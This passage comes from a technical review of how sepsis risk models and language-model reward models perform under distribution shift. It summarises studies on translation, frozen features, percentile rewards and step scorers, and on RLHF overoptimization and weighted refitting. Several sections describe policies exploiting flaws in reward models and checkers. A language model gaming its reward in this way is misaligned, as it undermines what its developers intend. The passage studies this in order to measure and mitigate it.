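Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the orders that define sepsis and made version 2 look more accurate. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the sepsis rate stayed at its earlier level and the sites had already used version 1 for alerts. Neither reason is conclusive, because opposite errors could cancel out and leave the rate unchanged, and the earlier records may already reflect version 1's alerts. The Houston study has the same weakness, since its alerts were live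 throughout. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the launch of Sepsis Watch, warns that retraining will have to account for such feedback.

The researchers at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the problem by running a model silently. This is harder once staff depend on the alerts, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently. A hospital could still record which orders followed an alert and have doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the scores. It could also withhold a random share of alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but that would need ethical approval.

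Regulation also limits refitting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and major changes normally require a new submission. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and the product keeps its intended use. The law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, including certain tools whose reasoning clinicians can review themselves.

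For a sepsis model, such a plan might allow retraining on a hospital's own records but keep the inputs and outcome definition fixed. It could require the new version to reach a minimum AUROC and PPV on later patients before it goes live. Those checks would use labels from the hospital's records, so the plan would also have to specify how to handle patients whose cultures and antibiotics followed an alert.

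## Reward models applied to new prompts, answers and languages

Hospital records show what happened to each patient, even if researchers disagree about how to define sepsis. Most answers from a language model have no comparable outcome. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then apply it to prompts for which nobody has compared answers, to answers from other language models, and to languages that were rare in the comparisons. To check the scores in a new setting, they need new comparisons or tasks with a known correct answer.

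### How developers build a reward model

The starting point is a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Inside the network, a prompt x and an answer y become a long list of numerical features, h(x, y). Developers replace the part that predicts words with a linear layer that outputs one number:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

Developers then fit the model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights w.

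A generative reward model instead reads an instruction, the prompt and two answers, and outputs the letter A or B for the better answer. The probability of each letter serves as the preference for that answer. Scoring a single answer therefore requires a reference answer to compare it with. The order of the answers can affect the result, so the model compares them in both orders and averages the probabilities.

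Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains a language model directly on the comparisons. The trained model then contains an implicit reward, which Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, write as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

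### Translated prompts and translated answers

In a prompt shift, the new prompts differ from those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts might have to score summaries of news articles. In an answer shift, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer language model or one trained against the reward model. Both are covariate shifts as long as people would still choose the same answer from any given pair.

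LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used translation to separate the two. They took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a data set of English texts, each with two summaries and a human choice between them. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the languages.

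| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the comparisons into ten bins by the probability the model gave to its higher-scoring answer. They then averaged the gap between that probability and the model's accuracy, weighting each bin by its size.

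In English, the model was 72.3% accurate, 22.3 points better than guessing. Translating the prompts removed about 10% of this advantage, and translating the answers removed 30%. Accuracy was no better when the prompt and answers were both in the new language, so the mismatch between languages did not cause the drop.

Prompts may matter less than answers because the two answers being compared share a prompt, so anything it adds to both rewards cancels out. Machine translation can also make a good summary harder to distinguish from a slightly worse one, which would lower accuracy only when the answers are translated. But LeVine and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less than they expected even with random prompts. This suggests a weakness in the model, since nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the original text. The model was probably relying on qualities of the summary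 alone, such as fluency.

The random prompts came from a second experiment, in which the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced each word with a set probability. As they damaged the answers more, accuracy at first fell faster than the model's confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. But good calibration doesn't help with choosing answers if the model's accuracy is no better than chance. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that the original human choices may no longer apply to badly damaged summaries. The translation results resembled those for a damage probability of about 15%, where the model is overconfident.

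They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the rewards themselves, using the score −log(e^r1 + e^r2), which is high when both rewards are low. Its AUROC for distinguishing translated cases from English ones was 0.73 when the answers were translated, 0.63 when the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. These values are too low for a reliable filter. The score also depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which training on comparisons does not determine, and it could mark two bad answers as unfamiliar even when they are familiar.

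### Explicit and implicit rewards under shift

Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which have the linear layer, with the implicit rewards from DPO. They trained both on one of three sets of comparisons, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same set and on five other data sets. They repeated this with three base models of 2 or 7 billion parameters and three random seeds.

On held-out pairs from the training set, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. This is effectively a tie, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen no reason to prefer either type of model. On the other data sets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The researchers put the implicit models' drop in accuracy at 3% on average and 7% at most.

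In two further tests, the researchers separated prompt shifts from answer shifts. For the prompt shift, they trained the models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, judged by the same annotators. For the answer shift, they kept the prompts and generated new answers with two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 chose between the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

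The difference also affected a language model trained using the rewards. After a first round of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, adjusted for answer length. Two more rounds on new prompts, using an explicit reward model to choose the better answers, raised this to 13.9%. Using the implicit reward instead raised it to only 11.1%.

A plausible reason is that the implicit reward depends on the probability of every word in an answer. A model may identify a good answer in an unfamiliar style but predict its exact wording poorly. Lin and colleagues similarly note that the implicit reward depends on how well the language model generates text.

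### Accuracy on newer benchmarks

Both studies used models that are small by current standards. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a general collection. They tested the models on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same source and on two outside benchmarks. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and HHH-Alignment tests whether answers are helpful, harmless and honest.

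The 8B model with a scalar output scored 69.3% on the source test and 74.1% on RewardBench. Moving to new data can't have improved the model, so RewardBench must contain easier pairs, perhaps because the two answers differ more in quality. As with the sepsis alerts, comparing accuracy across test sets mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the cases. LeVine and colleagues avoided this by testing on altered versions of the same pairs. The alternative is to compare several models on the same new pairs. The generative version scored 80.0% on RewardBench, higher than the scalar model, even though it scored only 66.8% on the source test.

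Other open reward models of about 8 billion parameters scored 89–90% on RewardBench. Their developers trained them on large sets of high-quality comparisons, so these results do not isolate the effect of a shift. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. One of these models beat Wang and colleagues' best 8B model by 90.4% to 85.1% on RewardBench but lost by 84.4% to 85.4% on HHH-Alignment. High accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence of high accuracy on another set of prompts, even when both are meant to test general quality.

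### Freezing part of the network

If training on the source comparisons overfits the features to them, keeping some parameters at their pretrained values might help on new data. Wang and colleagues tested this in the generative models by freezing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment, and training all the layers above. In the scalar models, they froze the base network's features and trained only what they call the nonlinear components. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

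| Model | Source test | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B scalar, frozen features | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| 8B generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B generative, frozen embeddings | 65.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| 3B scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B scalar, frozen features | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| 3B generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3B generative, frozen embeddings | 63.7 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

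For the 8B generative model, freezing raised the RewardBench score by 2.6 points and lowered the source test score by 1.4. For the 3B version, it lowered scores on the source test and both outside benchmarks. Freezing reduced source accuracy for all four models and improved only three of the eight results on outside benchmarks, all with 8B models.

Some of these differences may be noise. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 1.5 points, so the loss of 1.4 points could by itself be due to chance, although it appears in all four models. The gain of 2.6 points on RewardBench is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the researchers don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

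Wang and colleagues suspect that it matters which parameters are frozen, and that the embeddings may be the wrong ones to freeze at 3B. Another possible explanation is model size, because frozen features help only if they already contain the information required to predict reward, and a larger pretrained network is more likely to have such features. The scalar models' results are consistent with this explanation. Freezing lowered the 3B version's score on HHH-Alignment by 8.6 points and raised the 8B version's by 1.5.

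When medical risk models are transferred with some weights held fixed, those weights come from earlier patients' outcomes, and the rest are fitted to target data. In this kind of freezing, the frozen parameters come from predicting text, and the others are trained only on comparisons from the source. Because the fit uses no target data, it cannot show which parameters the new setting requires.

### Pretraining on answers without labels

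GRAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the features before any preference training. In the first stage, the language model learns to write two different answers to each prompt, one after the other. The loss is

−log π(y_a, y_b | x) = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

The second term trains the model to predict one answer from the other, which should teach it how answers to the same prompt tend to differ. This stage needs only pairs of answers, which a language model can easily generate, and no human choices between them. In the second stage, the model learns from labelled comparisons to output A or B.

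The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for A and B, and A is the labelled choice, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + 0.1d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which decreases as d grows. The added term penalises large gaps, so the total is lowest at σ(d) = 0.9, where d is about 2.2. For any one pair, training pushes the probability towards 90% instead of 100%. This limits overconfidence on the source data, but 90% may not be the right figure for new prompts.

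The 8B version of GRAM scored 70.4% on the source test, 85.1% on RewardBench and 85.4% on HHH-Alignment. The 3B version scored 70.6%, 83.6% and 81.9%. Unlike freezing, GRAM beat the scalar and generative baselines on all three tests at both sizes. With more labelled data, GRAM reached 91.6% on RewardBench.

A separate experiment tested how much unlabelled answers from the target task help. All the models learned from 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, but their pretraining differed:

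| Pretraining on 100,000 unlabelled pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General answers, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General answers, some summaries included | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Pairs from other tasks added 10.9 points, and replacing them with summaries added another 7.3 points. This approach uses target inputs without outcomes, as does the weighting method for risk models under covariate shift. However, this approach changes the features.

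The full version of GRAM, which had also learned from general comparisons, needed few labels for a new task. With 3,000 labelled summary comparisons it reached 75.6%, while a model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. A developer moving a reward model to a new task could therefore collect unlabelled answers first and then pay for a small number of labels. The labels are still necessary if people judge the new task by different standards, because unlabelled answers don't show which ones people prefer.

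### Why one slope does not fit every prompt

Rescaling all rewards by one factor, the reward-model version of re-estimating a common slope, assumes that a given gap in reward means the same thing on every prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *InfAlign*. They used one language model to generate 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen prompts, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. For each prompt, they plotted the reward of each answer against its rank among the 100. On most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and the size and pattern of the deviation varied by prompt.

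Suppose two prompts have 100 answers each, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the first prompt and between 0 and 4 on the second. A gap of 0.5 covers 50 answers on the first prompt but only 12 or 13 on the second. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't fix this, because equal gaps still cover different numbers of answers. Applying the same curve to both sets of rewards also fails, because a reward of 0.9 is near the top on the first prompt and in the lowest quarter on the second.

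Balashankar and colleagues correct this by replacing each reward with a percentile, which is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that have a lower reward, counting ties as half. This works like the regional corrections for heart disease, but with a separate correction for each prompt. It keeps the order of answers within a prompt and requires no human labels. With 100 sampled answers to a prompt, there is a 95% probability that every answer's estimated percentile is within about 14 points of its true value.

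The best of 100 poor answers gets a percentile near 100%, so a high percentile does not mean that an answer is good enough to use. Percentiles also depend on the base model, so replacing that model changes all of them.

"Calibrated" here means that rewards match ranks, whereas in medicine it means that predicted risks match observed rates. The ranks come from the reward model itself, so if the model puts the answers in the wrong order, the percentiles will be wrong too. Showing directly that preference probabilities are too high on some prompts and too low on others would require many human choices per prompt, but the helpfulness data have only one pair of answers per conversation. The experiment is also small, but it gives good reason to doubt that a slope estimated on an average of prompts will produce accurate probabilities on any particular one.

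### A step scorer moved between tasks

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can test a transferred scorer without asking anyone for preferences. *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model of the same name for groups of language-model agents that solve a problem in turns. One agent might plan the equations, another solve them and a third check the result. The model scores the conversation after each message, so a search can continue the promising versions and drop the others.

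MASPRM's training labels also come from a search. For each training problem, the system tries several alternative messages at each turn and follows them to a final answer, which scores +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. A message's value is the average score of the attempts that included it. MASPRM then trains on pairs of alternative messages from the same point in a conversation, using the Bradley–Terry loss to learn to score the higher-value message above the other.

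The researchers trained a 7B scorer on one data set and used it on another without refitting. GSM8K has grade-school word problems and MATH has competition problems, while MMLU and LogiQA test knowledge and logical reading. The agents always used the same 1.5B model. The baseline guided the search by the probability that the agents' own model assigned to each message. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Its last column divides the transferred scorer's gain over the baseline by the gain of a scorer trained on the test task.

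| Tested on | Baseline | Scorer from the other set | Scorer from the same set | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 73.6 (MATH) | 82.9 | 54% |
| MATH | 42.5 | 47.9 (GSM8K) | 51.8 | 58% |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 69.1 (LogiQA) | 75.2 | 59% |
| LogiQA | 36.5 | 41.8 (MMLU) | 45.5 | 59% |

Transfer between MATH and GSM8K works about equally well in both directions, relative to how much a learned scorer adds on each dataset. The MATH scorer loses 9.3 points on GSM8K compared with the local scorer, and the GSM8K scorer loses only 3.9 on MATH, but a learned scorer adds more than twice as much on GSM8K. Training on the harder MATH problems gives no advantage on the easier GSM8K ones.

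The transferred 7B scorer also solved about as many problems as a 1.5B scorer trained on the test task: 73.6% against 69.8% on GSM8K, 47.9% against 47.3% on MATH, 69.1% against 68.8% on MMLU, and 41.8% against 42.2% on LogiQA. A team with no training data for a new task could therefore do roughly as well with a larger scorer trained on a related task. Yazdani and colleagues did not try the mathematics scorers on the reading tasks or the reverse, so their results don't cover transfer between less similar tasks.

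Another test kept the scorer and replaced the agents. The scorer had learned from conversations between agents using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the new agents used Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Across the four data sets, the 7B scorer improved on the baseline by 8.7 to 13.0 points, compared with 9.0 to 20.4 points with the original agents. It also beat, by 4.0 to 8.0 points, a scorer of the same size that judges only final answers.

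Changing the agents causes both an answer shift and a concept shift. A message's value is the chance that the conversation will end in a correct answer, and that chance depends on the agent that continues it. A half-finished solution with an arithmetic slip has a low value if the next agent will copy the slip and a higher one if the next agent will catch it. The old scorer's estimates can therefore be wrong for the new agents even when it interprets every message correctly. However, the search compares alternative messages at the same point, so the scorer still helps if the message that is better with the old agents is usually better with the new ones too. The results suggest that it is, at least for these two model families.

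### What graders miss in other languages

Both answers in each pair were in the same language in the translation experiment, so it could measure whether a reward model ranks French summaries well, but not whether the model would mark down a French answer to an English question. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when graders ignored the language of the answer.

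A model covering English and eight Indian languages was trained with four automatic graders, for mathematics, structured data, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions. None of the graders scored the language of the answer, so a structured answer could earn full reward with English field names, and a multiple-choice answer needed only a letter.

After training, the model's score on MATH rose from 48.7% to 84.8%, and many results in Indian languages improved too, including multiple-choice tests and translation. But its Indian-language score fell sharply on XQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a given passage and is scored from 0 to 100 on how much its words overlap with the correct phrase. That score fell from 36.5 to 17.2, while the English score rose from 67.2 to 78.9. After training, the model wrote 91.7% of its answers to the Indian-language questions in English,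 up from 8.7%.

The training records may explain this. When the model had answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts, the Latin-script answers received 0.168 more reward on average, mostly from the graders for structured data and workplace tools. Script may not have caused the difference, since the answers may also have differed in correctness or length. Still, when graders are used across languages, training could discourage something users need even if each grader is accurate on its own task.

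Rescaling the rewards cannot repair this, because the graders' scores contain no information about the language of an answer. The remedy is the top step of the ladder of re-estimation, adding a feature. In a second version of the model, Raj and colleagues added a task of following instructions in Indian languages, with the reward

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the share of instructions that the answer follows, R_lang is the share of the answer's words in the requested script, and R_rep measures repetition. The researchers set the weights by hand. They also had to keep some English prompts in the mixture, because a model trained with only the Indian-language data and reward began to answer English questions in Indian scripts.

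The second version scored 50.4 on XQuAD in Indian languages, well above the model's score before either training run. It scored 13.9 points lower than the first version on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 13.1 points lower on a programming test. On translated instructions, the share of output in the correct script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, even though the model followed the instructions better. The researchers changed the tasks, the reward and several training settings together and used only one random seed, so they can't attribute the recovery to the language term.

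They then replaced the automatic graders with a learned judge that reads the whole answer. The judge is a generative reward model trained partly on comparisons in Indian languages, and it outscored a 235-billion-parameter reference model on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. Yet after 20 steps of training against the judge, the second version's XQuAD score in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7. That version improved by about five points at following instructions about a supplied passage, also in an Indian language.

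Language alone therefore can't explain the loss. Raj and colleagues suggest that a judge of helpfulness favours full explanations over the short phrases XQuAD requires, though they did not measure this. Answer lengths are consistent with their suggestion. The median XQuAD answer was 18 characters long for the second version before judge training, and 83 to 210 characters long for three judge-trained variants of the first version.

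A benchmark for a reward model in a new language should therefore include pairs that test these failures. For a Hindi question that asks only for a phrase, one pair could compare the correct Hindi phrase with its English translation, and another could compare it with a long Hindi paragraph. A model can rank ordinary pairs of Hindi answers accurately and still get both of these pairs wrong.

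## Reward models during the training they guide

Using a reward model to train a language model also shifts the kind of answers the reward model has to score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The comparisons used to train the reward model usually contain answers from the policy's starting version. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those and more like whatever earns a high score, including answers that the reward model overrates. This can lead to what researchers call overoptimization, in which the average score keeps rising but people eventually stop preferring the new answers and may like them less.

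Training a language model against a reward model causes an answer shift. This shift does more damage than a switch to another language model's answers, because training favors answers that the reward model wrongly scores high. Sepsis alerts also change later data, but patients do not adapt to raise their scores.

### The 2022 overoptimization experiments

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

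The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy, π_start. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] over answers y that the current policy π gives to prompts x. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the current policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the selected answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward followed the curve

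R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would return to zero at about 200 billion answers per prompt. The researchers chose the curve from results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

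Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gain of βd. It also covered much more distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 6, for example, represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

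Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking high scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of each gain in score is real, and halving every predicted gain would correct it. But this kind of noise cannot make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy may then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

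### What later studies have confirmed and changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also get worse at high KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this issue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

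gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer in the data is a suitable answer to a new prompt. When K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy has not yet used all the information in the data. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit. The largest useful K therefore grows with log M, and each doubling of a large data set adds only about 0.7 to it.

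Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The evidence that peak reward grows slowly and roughly logarithmically is strong, but the square root is less certain. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and they did not use human labels.

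The finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL divergence may not hold generally. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one training method severely overoptimized a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL divergences that did not cause immediate collapse in models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. A KL limit that worked for one model may therefore be wrong for another in the same family.

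### What each remedy re-estimates

| Remedy | Reward parameters refitted | Data used for the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | None | None |
| Fresh comparisons | All | Answers from the current policy, with new human choices |
| Importance weighting | All | Old comparisons, plus the probability of each answer under the old and current policies |

A distance penalty lowers the reward by λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so moving further from that policy helps only if the score rises by more than the penalty does. The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, but it keeps the policy closer to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

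The right value of λ is hard to choose. A strong penalty limits the policy to roughly the quality of its starting point, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward model (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty can also block an improvement. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced how often the policy exploited a faulty checker. Raising the penalty to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

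Collecting fresh comparisons repairs the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and refit the reward model before each one, and if α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of refitting. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, as does going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

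### Refitting on old comparisons

Collecting new comparisons takes time and money. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose refitting the reward model on existing comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Steingrimsson and colleagues' remedy for covariate shift in risk models works the same way, but its weights have to be estimated from the inputs, whereas a language model gives the probability of any answer directly.

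The weight of a comparison between answers y1 and y2 is

w = [π(y1 | x) / π_start(y1 | x)] × [π(y2 | x) / π_start(y2 | x)]

The full formula also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, but these cancel because training doesn't change them. The new reward model minimises the average of −w log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the old comparisons.

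This can change a reward model without any new labels. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. The starting policy writes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the current policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios of current to starting probability are 0.4, 0.75 and 5, and the weight of a pair is the product of its two answers' ratios.

| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
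|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 40% | 0.3 | 12% |
| Short and long | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Medium and long | 8% | 3.75 | 30% |

The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice and don't affect the fit. Suppose people choose the medium answer over either of the others 80% of the time and have no preference between short and long. The reward model is too simple to represent this, because its reward is b times the length, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3. Most of the old comparisons of two different answers are between short and medium, so the best fit is b = 0.45, which rewards length. Training against this reward would push the policy towards long answers, as in the example. The best fit on the weighted comparisons is b = −0.18, which correctly ranks medium above long.

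The new fit is also wrong elsewhere, since it ranks short above medium. It works only locally and will need replacing when the policy moves again. Given enough data, a reward model that could represent the preference for medium length would not need weighting.

Ackermann and colleagues' procedure has these steps:

1. Fit a reward model to comparisons of answers from the starting policy, as usual.
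2. Train the policy against it until the policy has written 100,000 answers.
3. Compute the probability of every answer in the old comparisons under the starting and current policies, and from these the weights.
4. Refit the reward model on the weighted comparisons.
5. Measure the distance penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, and reset the value network, a part of the training algorithm that predicts the average reward.
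6. Train the policy on another 100,000 answers, and repeat from step 3 if desired.

### The error bound and unstable weights

Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on how far the weighted fit can fall short of the best reward model of the same form, judged on the current policy's answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

4W·ℜ + W·C·√[(2/N) log(2/δ)]

N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and W is the largest possible weight. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this form can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. The proof assumes that C and W are finite and that the comparisons are independent draws from the starting policy. The starting policy must also give some probability to every answer the current policy might generate. The bound covers the reward model's loss and does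 not guarantee a better policy.

The whole bound is proportional to W. With the experiments' N of 278,496, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.005 if W = 1 but about 5 if W = 1,000, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Very large weights are normal for language models because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes one at a time. If the current policy makes each of 106 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1^106, or about 24,000. If it makes each token 10% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00001. A few comparisons then determine almost all of the fit.

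The effective sample size, roughly N divided by the average squared weight, measures how much information is left after weighting. In the three-answer example the average squared weight is 7.9, so 1,000 weighted comparisons are worth about 127 ordinary ones. In general, the average squared weight of a pair is at least e^(2·KL), so at a KL divergence of 5, all 278,496 comparisons are worth at most about 13 ordinary ones. Weighting can only shift emphasis among answers that the starting policy wrote, and it becomes unreliable once the policies' answers overlap little.

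The usual solution is to limit the weights. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that almost all practical implementations of importance weighting for training policies clip or mask large ratios, which brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. Ackermann and colleagues replace the starting policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% starting policy and 10% current policy, which keeps every weight below 10. They then raise each weight to the power 0.001, so no weight can exceed 1.0023 and a weight of one billionth becomes 0.98. The refit in their language-model experiments was therefore very close to an ordinary unweighted fit.

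### Where the improvement came from

An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. Training in two stages includes one weighted refit, and training in three stages includes two.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
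|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat ordinary RLHF in every row, and also when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge (70.4% against 57.0%). The refits add little training time. For the smallest model, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary RLHF. Only the results in the first row are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points.

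But the procedure changes other things besides the reward model, and a separate test on the smallest model suggests that the refit contributed little. Ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the value network raised this to 60.0%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference point of the distance penalty gave 67.5%. The full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The refit accounts for about one point of the nine-point gain, which is less than the usual variation between seeds.

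Moving the reference point changes the optimal policy in the same way as weakening the penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy is proportional to π_start(y | x) e^(r/λ). If the reference moves to that policy and training starts again, the exponent doubles, as it would if λ were halved. However, Ackermann and colleagues could not match their results by tuning λ in ordinary RLHF. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise found that moving the reference gave about the same proxy reward as training without it, but a significantly higher true reward, and suggests that the difference comes from the path training takes.

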